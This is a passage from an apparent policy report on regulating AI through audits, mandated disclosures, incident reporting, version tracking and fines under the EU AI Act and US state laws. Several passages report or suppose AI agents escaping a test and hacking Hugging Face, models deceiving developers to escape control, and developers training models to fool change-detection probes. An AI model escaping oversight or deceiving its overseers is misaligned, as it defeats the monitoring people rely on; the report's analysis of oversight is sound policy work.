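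In the model, an outside auditor who depends on the client for payment reports 90 percent of the faults it finds, which looks too generous. Ordinary auditors in Gujarat falsely passed 29 percent of what they measured, so they missed or hid at least 29 percent of the violations, and more if any plants were within the limit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the Gujarat auditors may never have taken the readings and so may not have found the violations they failed to report. But they suggest that the difference between grade 2 and grade 3 for control could be larger than the model implies.

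The paper provisionally suggests grade 2 in all three respects for high-risk systems. A hiring-software provider that assesses itself under the AI Act would get at most grade 1 for control. An Illinois auditor would get grade 2 for control, but a lower overall grade if it relied on ordinary logs that the developer could have edited.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Nobody has a reliable count of qualified AI auditors, and California's register may not provide one before 2029. Even then, it will include the people and firms that have signed up, whether or not they are competent. In January 2026 frontier audits were still at the pilot stage, so hardly anyone had experience examining a whole AI company. Brundage and colleagues say that increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality is among the most urgent challenges.

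Frontier audits need few people. The Carnegie Endowment counted five to ten frontier companies. If each annual audit took ten people six months, auditing them all would take the equivalent of 25 to 50 full-time auditors. But these auditors would have to understand frontier models well enough to question the people who build them, and the AI companies want to hire the same experts.

Higher pay would help recruit auditors. When the Gujarat researchers offered a fee that covered the cost of the work, more certified auditors volunteered than they could use. But those auditors were already trained, whereas higher fees for AI audits would at first draw people away from safety research or government. Illinois makes recruitment somewhat easier by letting a firm qualify through experts it has hired or contracted, so an accounting firm could enter the market without retraining its accountants.

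Virginia has ordered a study on licensing AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition. Licensing and supervision might keep out bad auditors, but they cost money and can also keep out good ones. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that a Californian agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. If fifty auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a six-person research group could not.

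A shortage of auditors could either strengthen or weaken their independence. When auditors are scarce, one can easily replace a client that fires it, so it has less reason to please the companies it audits. But there are so few frontier developers to audit that it may have no other client to turn to. Companies that face a legal deadline will accept whoever is available, and regulators may find it awkward to disqualify an auditor when nobody else can take over its work.

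After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU set stricter requirements for notified bodies, which certify medical devices, and made them carry out more thorough checks. Too few of them had the capacity to do the extra work in time, so in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028 to avoid shortages in hospitals. An AI law that demands better auditors without first paying to train them could be delayed for the same reason, although the pressure to delay it may be weaker because hospitals need scanners more urgently than most companies need a new AI model.

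## Whether required disclosures let outsiders check a company

An audit lets a few people examine a company's internal workings, while disclosure is cheaper and informs many more people. The frontier AI laws of California and New York depend on disclosure because neither requires an audit. But a published document protects people only if someone outside the company reads it, spots a problem and has the power to act.

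### Four kinds of transparency

AI laws direct information to four audiences, and each can do different things with it.

| Who receives it | Example | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Notice that software will score a job application | Complain, sue or apply elsewhere |
| Everyone | A frontier developer's safety framework | Compare companies and expose broken promises |
| Companies that build on a model | An account of the model's abilities and limits | Choose another model or design around its faults |
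| Regulators | Confidential risk assessments | Demand more evidence, order changes or impose fines |

A disclosure written for one audience is rarely much use to another. Job applicants in New York City need to know that software will score them, and would learn little from a developer's hundred-page safety report. A bank that builds a loan assistant needs to know which languages the model handles badly. Regulators can receive details that would help an attacker if published, but the public then has to trust the agency to read them.

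### What the EU requires

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must give the AI Office technical documentation when it asks. They must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data using an official template. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds a standard documentation form. Providers that sign the code also agree to answer within 14 days when companies that build on their models ask further questions.

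For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties such as evaluating the model and protecting it from theft. Under the Code, providers write two main documents to meet these duties. In a safety framework, the provider explains how it will decide whether any of its models is too dangerous. In a model report, it argues that a particular model is not too dangerous by that standard. Providers must consider at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must set measurable limits in advance, but they choose the limits themselves. Outside evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one that already complies or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.

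The AI Office receives both documents, but the public gets summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore often compare a provider's promises with its results when an outside researcher cannot. By January 2026, Meta had not signed the Code, and xAI had signed only its safety and security chapter. Both companies still have to comply with the Act.

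### What California and New York require

The two state laws require developers to disclose much more to the public. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* finds their disclosure rules nearly identical. A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using models internally. Neither law specifies which tests a developer must run or what result should stop a release.

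Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. It describes the model's intended uses and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. They may black out trade secrets and security details in the published documents, but they must describe the removed material as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

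SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework as well as disclose it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent", but that is a fair description only of the framework, which is mostly a plan.

### From promise to legal duty

Before SB 53, a company that skipped a test it had promised mainly risked bad publicity. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

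Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, for example against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have used them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model could not do, but it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

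The Midas Project could make this accusation within days, without inside access, because OpenAI had to publish both its framework and its report on the model. That is good evidence that disclosure helps outsiders find possible breaches. But outsiders could not settle the dispute from the published documents, because OpenAI said it had no definitive test of whether a model can work independently for long periods and relied on substitutes.

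Making promises binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises five safety tests and runs four, while its rival promises three and runs all three. The first developer has broken the law and the rival has complied, even though the first ran more tests. The requirements of California's SB 53 were already modest. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the companies covered by the law "are basically already doing these things". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly finds that the state proposals that became law were the ones closest to industry practice.

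In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. In 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as changes, slightly under half of all changes loosened a commitment.

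California's law is probably not the main reason developers weakened their commitments. Among the eight revisions that developers explained publicly, the share of weakened commitments was 78 percent before the law took effect and 72 percent afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect, and some developers may have anticipated the law.

### Changes that readers cannot find

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation of a revision could tell which commitments had changed and in which direction. For 64 percent of 392 material changes, the reader could not. In about half of these cases, the developer had mentioned the general type of change. Readers missed 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

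For example, Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of ability in AI research as speeding up progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. In the next version, DeepMind dropped the number and compared progress with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. An outsider could have tried to measure a doubling, but would struggle to show that a model had passed the new threshold.

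The 64 percent figure depends on a strict reading. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the coding, and no other person independently checked Zhu's decisions. The coders often disagreed about how specific an explanation had to be. On the most lenient count, developers failed to mention 30 percent of the changes. That figure is safer to rely on, and it is still large for a document with legal force.

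SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and justify the change. Its text seems to let a company loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model the next day and announce the new rule on 31 March. The EU's Code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and the AI Office must receive the update within five business days. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes such a list, and a marked-up copy would provide the same information with almost no extra work. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Readers of its explanation of that revision could not identify 58 of the 86 changes.

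A list of changes would also help auditors. An Illinois auditor who checks a developer against its current framework may not notice that the developer promised more in last year's version.

### What transparency scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100. It is the latest edition of the longest-running comparison of AI companies' openness. A company earns points by disclosing facts such as its main sources of training data, the computing power it used, or how it tested for risks. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six that did not, and let companies respond.

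| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

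The fall in scores since 2024 overstates how much less companies disclose, because the researchers changed the indicators and added new companies. But part of the fall is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 and withheld both a year later. Companies that had signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than the others, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The researchers finished scoring before SB 53 took effect and before the AI Office could enforce the EU's duties, so the 2025 scores are mainly a baseline for what companies disclose when little compels them.

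A developer can gain a point by clearly describing a poor practice, so a high score does not mean that a company is safe. It does not even mean that the company's disclosures are true. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades safety more directly. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, partly for relatively strong transparency. France's Mistral came last, although the EU has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

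### Secrets and unread documents

A company can have good reasons to keep information private. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to summarise their training data. The company argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A rival could learn something from a detailed list of sources. A broad category such as "public web pages" reveals much less, but an author can't use it to check whether a particular book is in the data.

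Disclosing some details would help attackers as well as outsiders checking the company. If a developer disclosed that it reviews only one in twenty of its AI agents' actions, outsiders could judge whether that was enough, but a dishonest employee would also learn how likely misuse was to go unnoticed.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, question whether anyone would enforce accurate disclosure. Supporters often compare AI documentation to nutrition labels, but when the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Disclosures about training data are harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a model's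 training data from the finished model.

AB 2013 has the same weakness. The law names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on its unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Honest disclosure can cost far more if it helps copyright owners sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company with something to hide may therefore prefer to risk the penalty.

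Even willing readers may struggle to find the right document. AB 2013 lets each company choose its own format and post the information on its own website. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated system that collects model documentation scattered across public sources. Some companies also replace or withdraw old versions. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file without changing its version number or address. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance document, so readers could see its list of changes but not check the list against those versions.

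### Registers, tiered access and insiders

Public registers would solve the filing problem cheaply. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, and could also keep every dated version of their frameworks there. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for disclosures. The EU has a common template for training data summaries, but providers still post the summaries on their own sites.

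Tiered access protects secrets by giving the public a summary, qualified researchers more detail, and regulators the full record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that companies use only internally. It lists what developers should disclose about such a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, partly in public documents and partly in private reports to regulators. The private reports help only if officials can evaluate them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but says the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

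A company's disclosures cannot reveal problems that it has missed or ignored. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July test in which its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If this is true, OpenAI's public statements would have misled readers, and only an insider or a victim could have corrected them.

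SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a test network might see AI agents escape from it and have no protection under SB 53. Illinois also has whistleblower provisions, but New York's RAISE Act has none. Signatories of the EU's Code promise not to retaliate against staff who take safety concerns to the authorities.

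Neither California's law nor New York's gives similar protection to outside researchers. A developer can close the account of someone who tests its safeguards without permission, even if the tests would show that its transparency report is wrong. Legislators could protect researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a weakness privately before publishing it.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

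Shen and colleagues draw on older research which found that disclosure works when it changes what readers do and that change pushes the company to improve. American home buyers can receive 50 different disclosure forms for a federal home loan, too many to understand, so the forms do little to stop predatory lending. Readers also need an alternative to the company's product. Someone who objects to how a chatbot's developer collected training data may find that every rival collected it the same way.

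Companies may also respond in ways legislators did not intend. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company risked less by declaring sesame than by leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly warn of every conceivable risk, leaving readers unable to tell which warnings mattered.

Businesses that buy AI have more influence than individual users. A hospital can refuse to sign until the developer supplies test results for patients like its own, and can write the promised accuracy into the contract. Public rankings can also prompt companies to disclose more, at least for a while. When the Transparency Index asked companies for reports in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A year later, several large companies did not submit a report.

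A disclosure's specificity matters as much as who reads it. If a developer writes only "we test our models for dangerous cyber abilities", outsiders have nothing to check. If it publishes the test, the score at which it will hold a model back and the model's score, a rival, a journalist or a regulator can show when it has released a model that reached that threshold.

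## Whether obligations can follow a system that keeps changing

A published test score is useful only while it describes the system that people are using. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days, but the model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

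A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change many parts of the system separately, including the weights, the standing instructions, the safety filters and the hardware. Companies that build on the model make their own changes, and users use it in ways that nobody tested. An employer that buys hiring software may control little except the cutoff score.

Suppose a developer changes a model three times a year on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that an audit still describes the current version after *t* years is:

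e^(−3*t*)

After six months, the chance that the audited version is still the current one is about 22 percent. Over a year, an annual audit would describe the current version about a third of the time. Many changes are harmless, so the audit's findings may stay true for longer, but confirming this requires testing again.

### What the AI Act requires after sale

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks for as long as it exists. A company that sells hiring software, for example, has to identify the risks it can foresee, reduce them, and revise its plans when data from real use contradict them.

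The tool must also record events automatically, including events that could reveal a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act lists the minimum contents of these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and who verified the match. A hiring tool's log might therefore omit which version of a model scored an applicant. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, so the record may be gone if an applicant sues after a year.

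Quality management, the one area with a finished harmonised standard, includes written procedures for handling changes and a testing schedule. Post-market monitoring requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and to check that it still complies. Employers know whom they interviewed and hired, so the provider of a hiring tool needs their help with this. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so providers will know less about some of the most consequential uses.

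The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires the Commission only to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. Providers of hiring and credit systems will have three months to use it before their main duties begin.

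### How quickly companies must report incidents

The EU has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the largest general-purpose models. The table compares both with the three state frontier AI laws. It uses the European Commission's *Article 73* for high-risk systems and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) for the states.

| Rule | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
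| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
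| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |

A short reporting deadline gives officials an earlier warning but less information. The EU partly avoids this trade-off by letting a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later. No deadline helps if the company fails to notice the incident. California alleges that OpenAI failed for weeks to notice that its agents had escaped from a test.

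The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline for reporting it. In the EU, a serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that starts to discriminate illegally against women could trigger a report. The state frontier laws would not cover the hiring tool, because they apply to events such as a catastrophe caused by a model, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control.

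After an incident in the EU, the provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule works well if the provider controls the whole system, but if the system uses another company's model, that company may update or retire the model before anyone can examine the fault. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the incident report, so it needs staff who can quickly judge whether a fault is likely to recur.

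Some of these duties may already apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* says monitoring and incident reporting duties began on 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. If so, they began two years before the requirements the monitoring is supposed to check.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* cites a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. The provider of a hiring tool decides whether a change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself.

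The Act's definition of "substantial modification" does not depend on who makes the change. If a hiring tool runs on another company's model and that company replaces the model, the tool may have been substantially modified without the tool's provider knowing.

Replacing a model could also end the exemption for systems already on the market, which lasts only until a system's design changes significantly. A company that trains its own model can keep the same design for years, but one that uses a supplier's model must switch when the supplier retires it. If regulators treat the switch as a significant design change, the exemption will be short for many products. If they don't, a company could replace the most important part of an old tool and still avoid the new rules.

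### An audit that expired

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long a fairness audit's results stay accurate. Facchini asked language models to act as a venture capital fund, read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, and decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university changed. Some founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and others less prestigious universities in the same countries.

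In September 2025, Facchini tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large. Each full test took 5,400 requests. Within nine months of the first test, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. A year after the first test, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way.

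In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average (0.47 standard deviations). When a model with the same dated name received an identical prompt in 2026, the gap was about €13,000 (0.37 standard deviations). Founders with French names also no longer had an advantage over those with White American names.

The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is moderately strong. Facchini compared nine effects, and together they changed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). But the study used only 36 names, and no single change passed the strictest statistical test. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite gap was 0.38, almost the same as in September. The 2025 data do not include which model produced each response, so the study cannot show what OpenAI changed, if anything.

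Facchini also tested newer models from the same four companies, and one from Anthropic. Every model favoured elite founders in all sixteen tests that used the original pitch, but the size and form of the advantage varied. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its replacement funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported an improvement.

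These results do not show illegal discrimination, because venture funding is not a high-risk use under the AI Act and a Harvard degree is not a protected characteristic. They also come from one invented task. The companies' own documents are stronger evidence that an audit can become out of date without warning. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire generally available models, but each gave three months for its model in the study. Google states no minimum notice period for its stable models. Since 8 October 2026, it has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the old name still works but leads to a different model. None of the public contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model, though large customers may negotiate better terms.

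### Tying evidence to a version

Facchini proposes that every response should identify the model version that produced it, and that a retirement notice or a redirected name should trigger a new audit. Companies that use a model should choose a fixed version where they can and save the exact prompt they tested. Regulators could also require audits of a whole family of models, because a bias that all its members share may survive an update. Such an audit would help an employer know what to look for, but it could not show whether the current version meets a numerical limit, since the size of the bias changed.

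Version labels also need to be reliable. Ristea and Mavroudis examined the most detailed label available, a code OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. In 69,600 observations over two months, none of the six model names they checked, including those with fixed dates, consistently corresponded to a single configuration. A new code may reflect only a harmless change of hardware, so requiring a full audit for every new code would waste money.

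They suggest two other ways to identify a system. Secure hardware could produce a cryptographic record of what the developer is running, which would be hard to fake but would need the developer's cooperation. Outsiders could also send the model a standard set of questions and look for changes in its answers. This wouldn't need the developer's permission, but a developer that knew the questions could train a new version to answer them as the old one did.

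### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can let medical device software improve without reviewing every update. A company normally needs a new clearance, which can take months, before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve planned changes together with the original device. The FDA published final guidance on such changes for AI devices two years later.

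The company submits what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each intended change and explains how the company will collect new data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. The plan must also assess the risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version to hospitals without another application, but only if that version still finds at least 92 percent of strokes in a reserved set of scans. The company would keep the test results for inspectors. Detecting tumours would be a new purpose, so it would need a new application.

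The FDA has to judge the test before it sees any results, which takes more expertise than checking a finished report. It also has to anticipate how a company could abuse the plan. If an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a company that tries twenty such versions has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. A good plan limits repeated attempts or requires fresh test data. Inspectors must later check that the company followed the plan.

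The AI Act contains a similar idea. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a system that keeps learning after sale needs no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. But while the FDA reviews the plan for a medical device, the provider of a hiring tool in the EU approves its own. Providers could plan very broad changes, and an authority might discover this only after something went wrong.

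Advance approval suits software with one task and an agreed test. It is much less suitable for a frontier model, because the developer cannot list in advance every ability that further training might produce. A hiring company that rents a model also cannot plan its supplier's updates, but it could promise to test each new version on past job applications before switching, provided the supplier kept the old version running in the meantime.

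### Audits with conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by assurance level and having auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion remains valid. A conclusion might apply only to one version of a model with a particular safety filter and no internet access. If the developer removed the filter, the conclusion would lapse automatically.

Under the proposal, auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes. This suits the way AI changes better than the yearly audits in Illinois and New York City.

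A regulator would have to define which events cause an audit to lapse, require companies to report them, and keep a public record of which audits were still valid. It would also have to decide what happens after one audit lapses and before the next is complete. If a hospital had to stop using its software whenever a supplier changed the model, routine maintenance could disrupt patient care. But a company could rely on an expired audit indefinitely if the lapse had no consequences.

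Automatic tests could cover much of this gap. A company could repeat the original tests immediately after a change, continue if the results stayed within agreed limits, and have an auditor review the rest within a fixed period. Even a large automatic test can miss small changes, though. With 5,400 requests per version, Facchini could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 standard deviations in the elite gap, but only larger changes in the effects of a founder's origin.

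Triggers can also discourage improvements. A developer that must pay for a new audit whenever it changes a safety filter may postpone a useful repair. Regulators could let urgent security fixes take effect at once and require tests afterwards. They would also need enough auditors available at short notice, but qualified auditors are already scarce.

### Who is responsible for a shared system

It makes sense to give the employer and the software company the duties each can carry out, since the employer sees who it hires and the software company can test the model. The AI Act mostly does this. The software company, as provider, tests and documents the system, while the employer, as deployer, follows the instructions, assigns people to oversee the system and monitors how it works. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

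The vendor and the deployer may each expect the other to do the monitoring. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which draws on one adviser's work with deployers, describes the common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". New York City, by contrast, puts every duty on the employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi criticise the city's audit rules for giving no guidance on whether small updates require a new audit, even though vendors may update parts of a hiring system continuously.

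Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider when it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known faults, and access for testing.

But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A small company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could acquire a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. The exception is fair to a developer that never wanted its product used in hiring, but it also lets developers avoid helping by adding a sentence to their terms. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026)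 calls for clearer limits on what companies outside the high-risk tier owe to those that modify their systems.

When a hiring company builds on another company's general-purpose model, the two must agree in writing on the information, access and help that the hiring company needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms. These could address the problem Facchini found by requiring advance notice of model changes and a period in which the old version stays available. But a large supplier could refuse such terms because its customers have few alternatives. A legal minimum notice period, with an exception for urgent safety repairs, would protect small companies better.

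### Whether duties should begin before release

The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before release, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions, though lawyers disagree about how far this exclusion reaches. Internal use can still count as putting a system into service, so an employer that builds a hiring tool for its own use has a provider's duties even if it never sells the tool.

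Most duties for hiring software can reasonably begin when someone first uses it on real applicants, because nobody is rejected when it is tested on old applications. Record-keeping has to start earlier, because a company may be unable to trace where its training data came from after the product is finished.

Frontier models can cause harm before release, since a thief can steal the weights or an agent can escape during a test. The state frontier laws address part of this danger by requiring quarterly reports on internal use. Amodei's plan would start earlier, with a risk assessment at the beginning of training.

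Requiring a full assessment that early would mostly produce paperwork, because developers train many experimental models that they never release. Legislators could instead require one before events that create a new danger, such as a very large training run or an agent's first access to the internet.

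## Whether regulators can find breaches and punish them

An employer in New York City that skips its yearly bias audit saves the auditor's fee. It also avoids publishing figures that a rejected applicant could use in court. Against this, it risks a fine. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described such choices as a calculation. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

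The chance of punishment is often lower than it looks, because officials have to notice a breach, prove it and then decide to act. If each step succeeds 30 percent of the time, only 2.7 percent of breaches are punished.

### Three fines worked out

New York City can fine an employer up to $500 for the first day it uses an unaudited hiring tool and up to $1,500 for each later day. Fines for a full year could therefore reach $546,500. If an audit costs $20,000, a 3.7 percent chance of paying the full fine is enough to make the audit worth buying.

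California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). If a developer of that size could make an extra $10 million by skipping a promised safety test and launching a few days early, a single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

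The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so it grows with the company. But the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum lags when a company is growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four such quarters would make the maximum fine $168 million, while four quarters at the 2026 rate would make it about $2 billion.

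| Breach | Assumed gain | Maximum penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City: a year without a bias audit | $20,000 | $546,500 | 3.7% |
| California: one skipped safety test | $10 million | $1 million | Even 100% is too low |
| EU: the same test, turnover of $5.6 billion | $10 million | $168 million | 6% |
| EU: the same test, turnover of $68 billion | $10 million | $2.04 billion | 0.5% |

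The gains in the table are invented, and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. A California court could count several violations, although it would need more than ten to outweigh the gain in this example. Companies also have other reasons to comply, including their reputation with customers and staff. Still, the comparison suggests that fines in New York City and the EU are large enough to deter companies if regulators can catch offenders, while California's fine is too small to deter a large developer by itself.

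### Sanctions that escalate

Regulators seldom start with a fine. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with advice and persuasion, then escalate to warnings, fines and finally exclusion from the market only if a company does not cooperate. They should ease off when the company improves. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, because most cases should be resolved there.

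Persuasion saves money, since a conversation costs much less than a court case, and it avoids antagonising companies that broke a rule by mistake. But it works much better when the company knows that tougher action could follow. A regulator also needs steps between a warning letter and a shutdown. If those are its only options, the company may correctly guess that it will never be shut down.

The EU's powers over general-purpose models follow this pattern closely. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. If these fail, its AI Office can demand information, ask for access to a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. New York City's hiring law and California's SB 53 give officials few options between a warning and a fine, and neither lets them take a product off the market.

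The EU's most severe sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, may deter developers less than it seems to. Thousands of European companies could depend on a leading model, and withdrawing it would hurt them as well as its developer. The Commission is more likely to restrict one dangerous feature or delay a new release, and a developer would find those threats more credible.

Long conversations can also make a regulator too friendly with the companies it supervises. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in the negotiations, so that someone would object to a lenient deal. The AI Office's dialogues with developers are private. Outsiders can complain to it, but they cannot see what a developer promised in return for leniency.

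### What auditors found in New York City

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, since July 2023. The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement and published the results in December 2025 as *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

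The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

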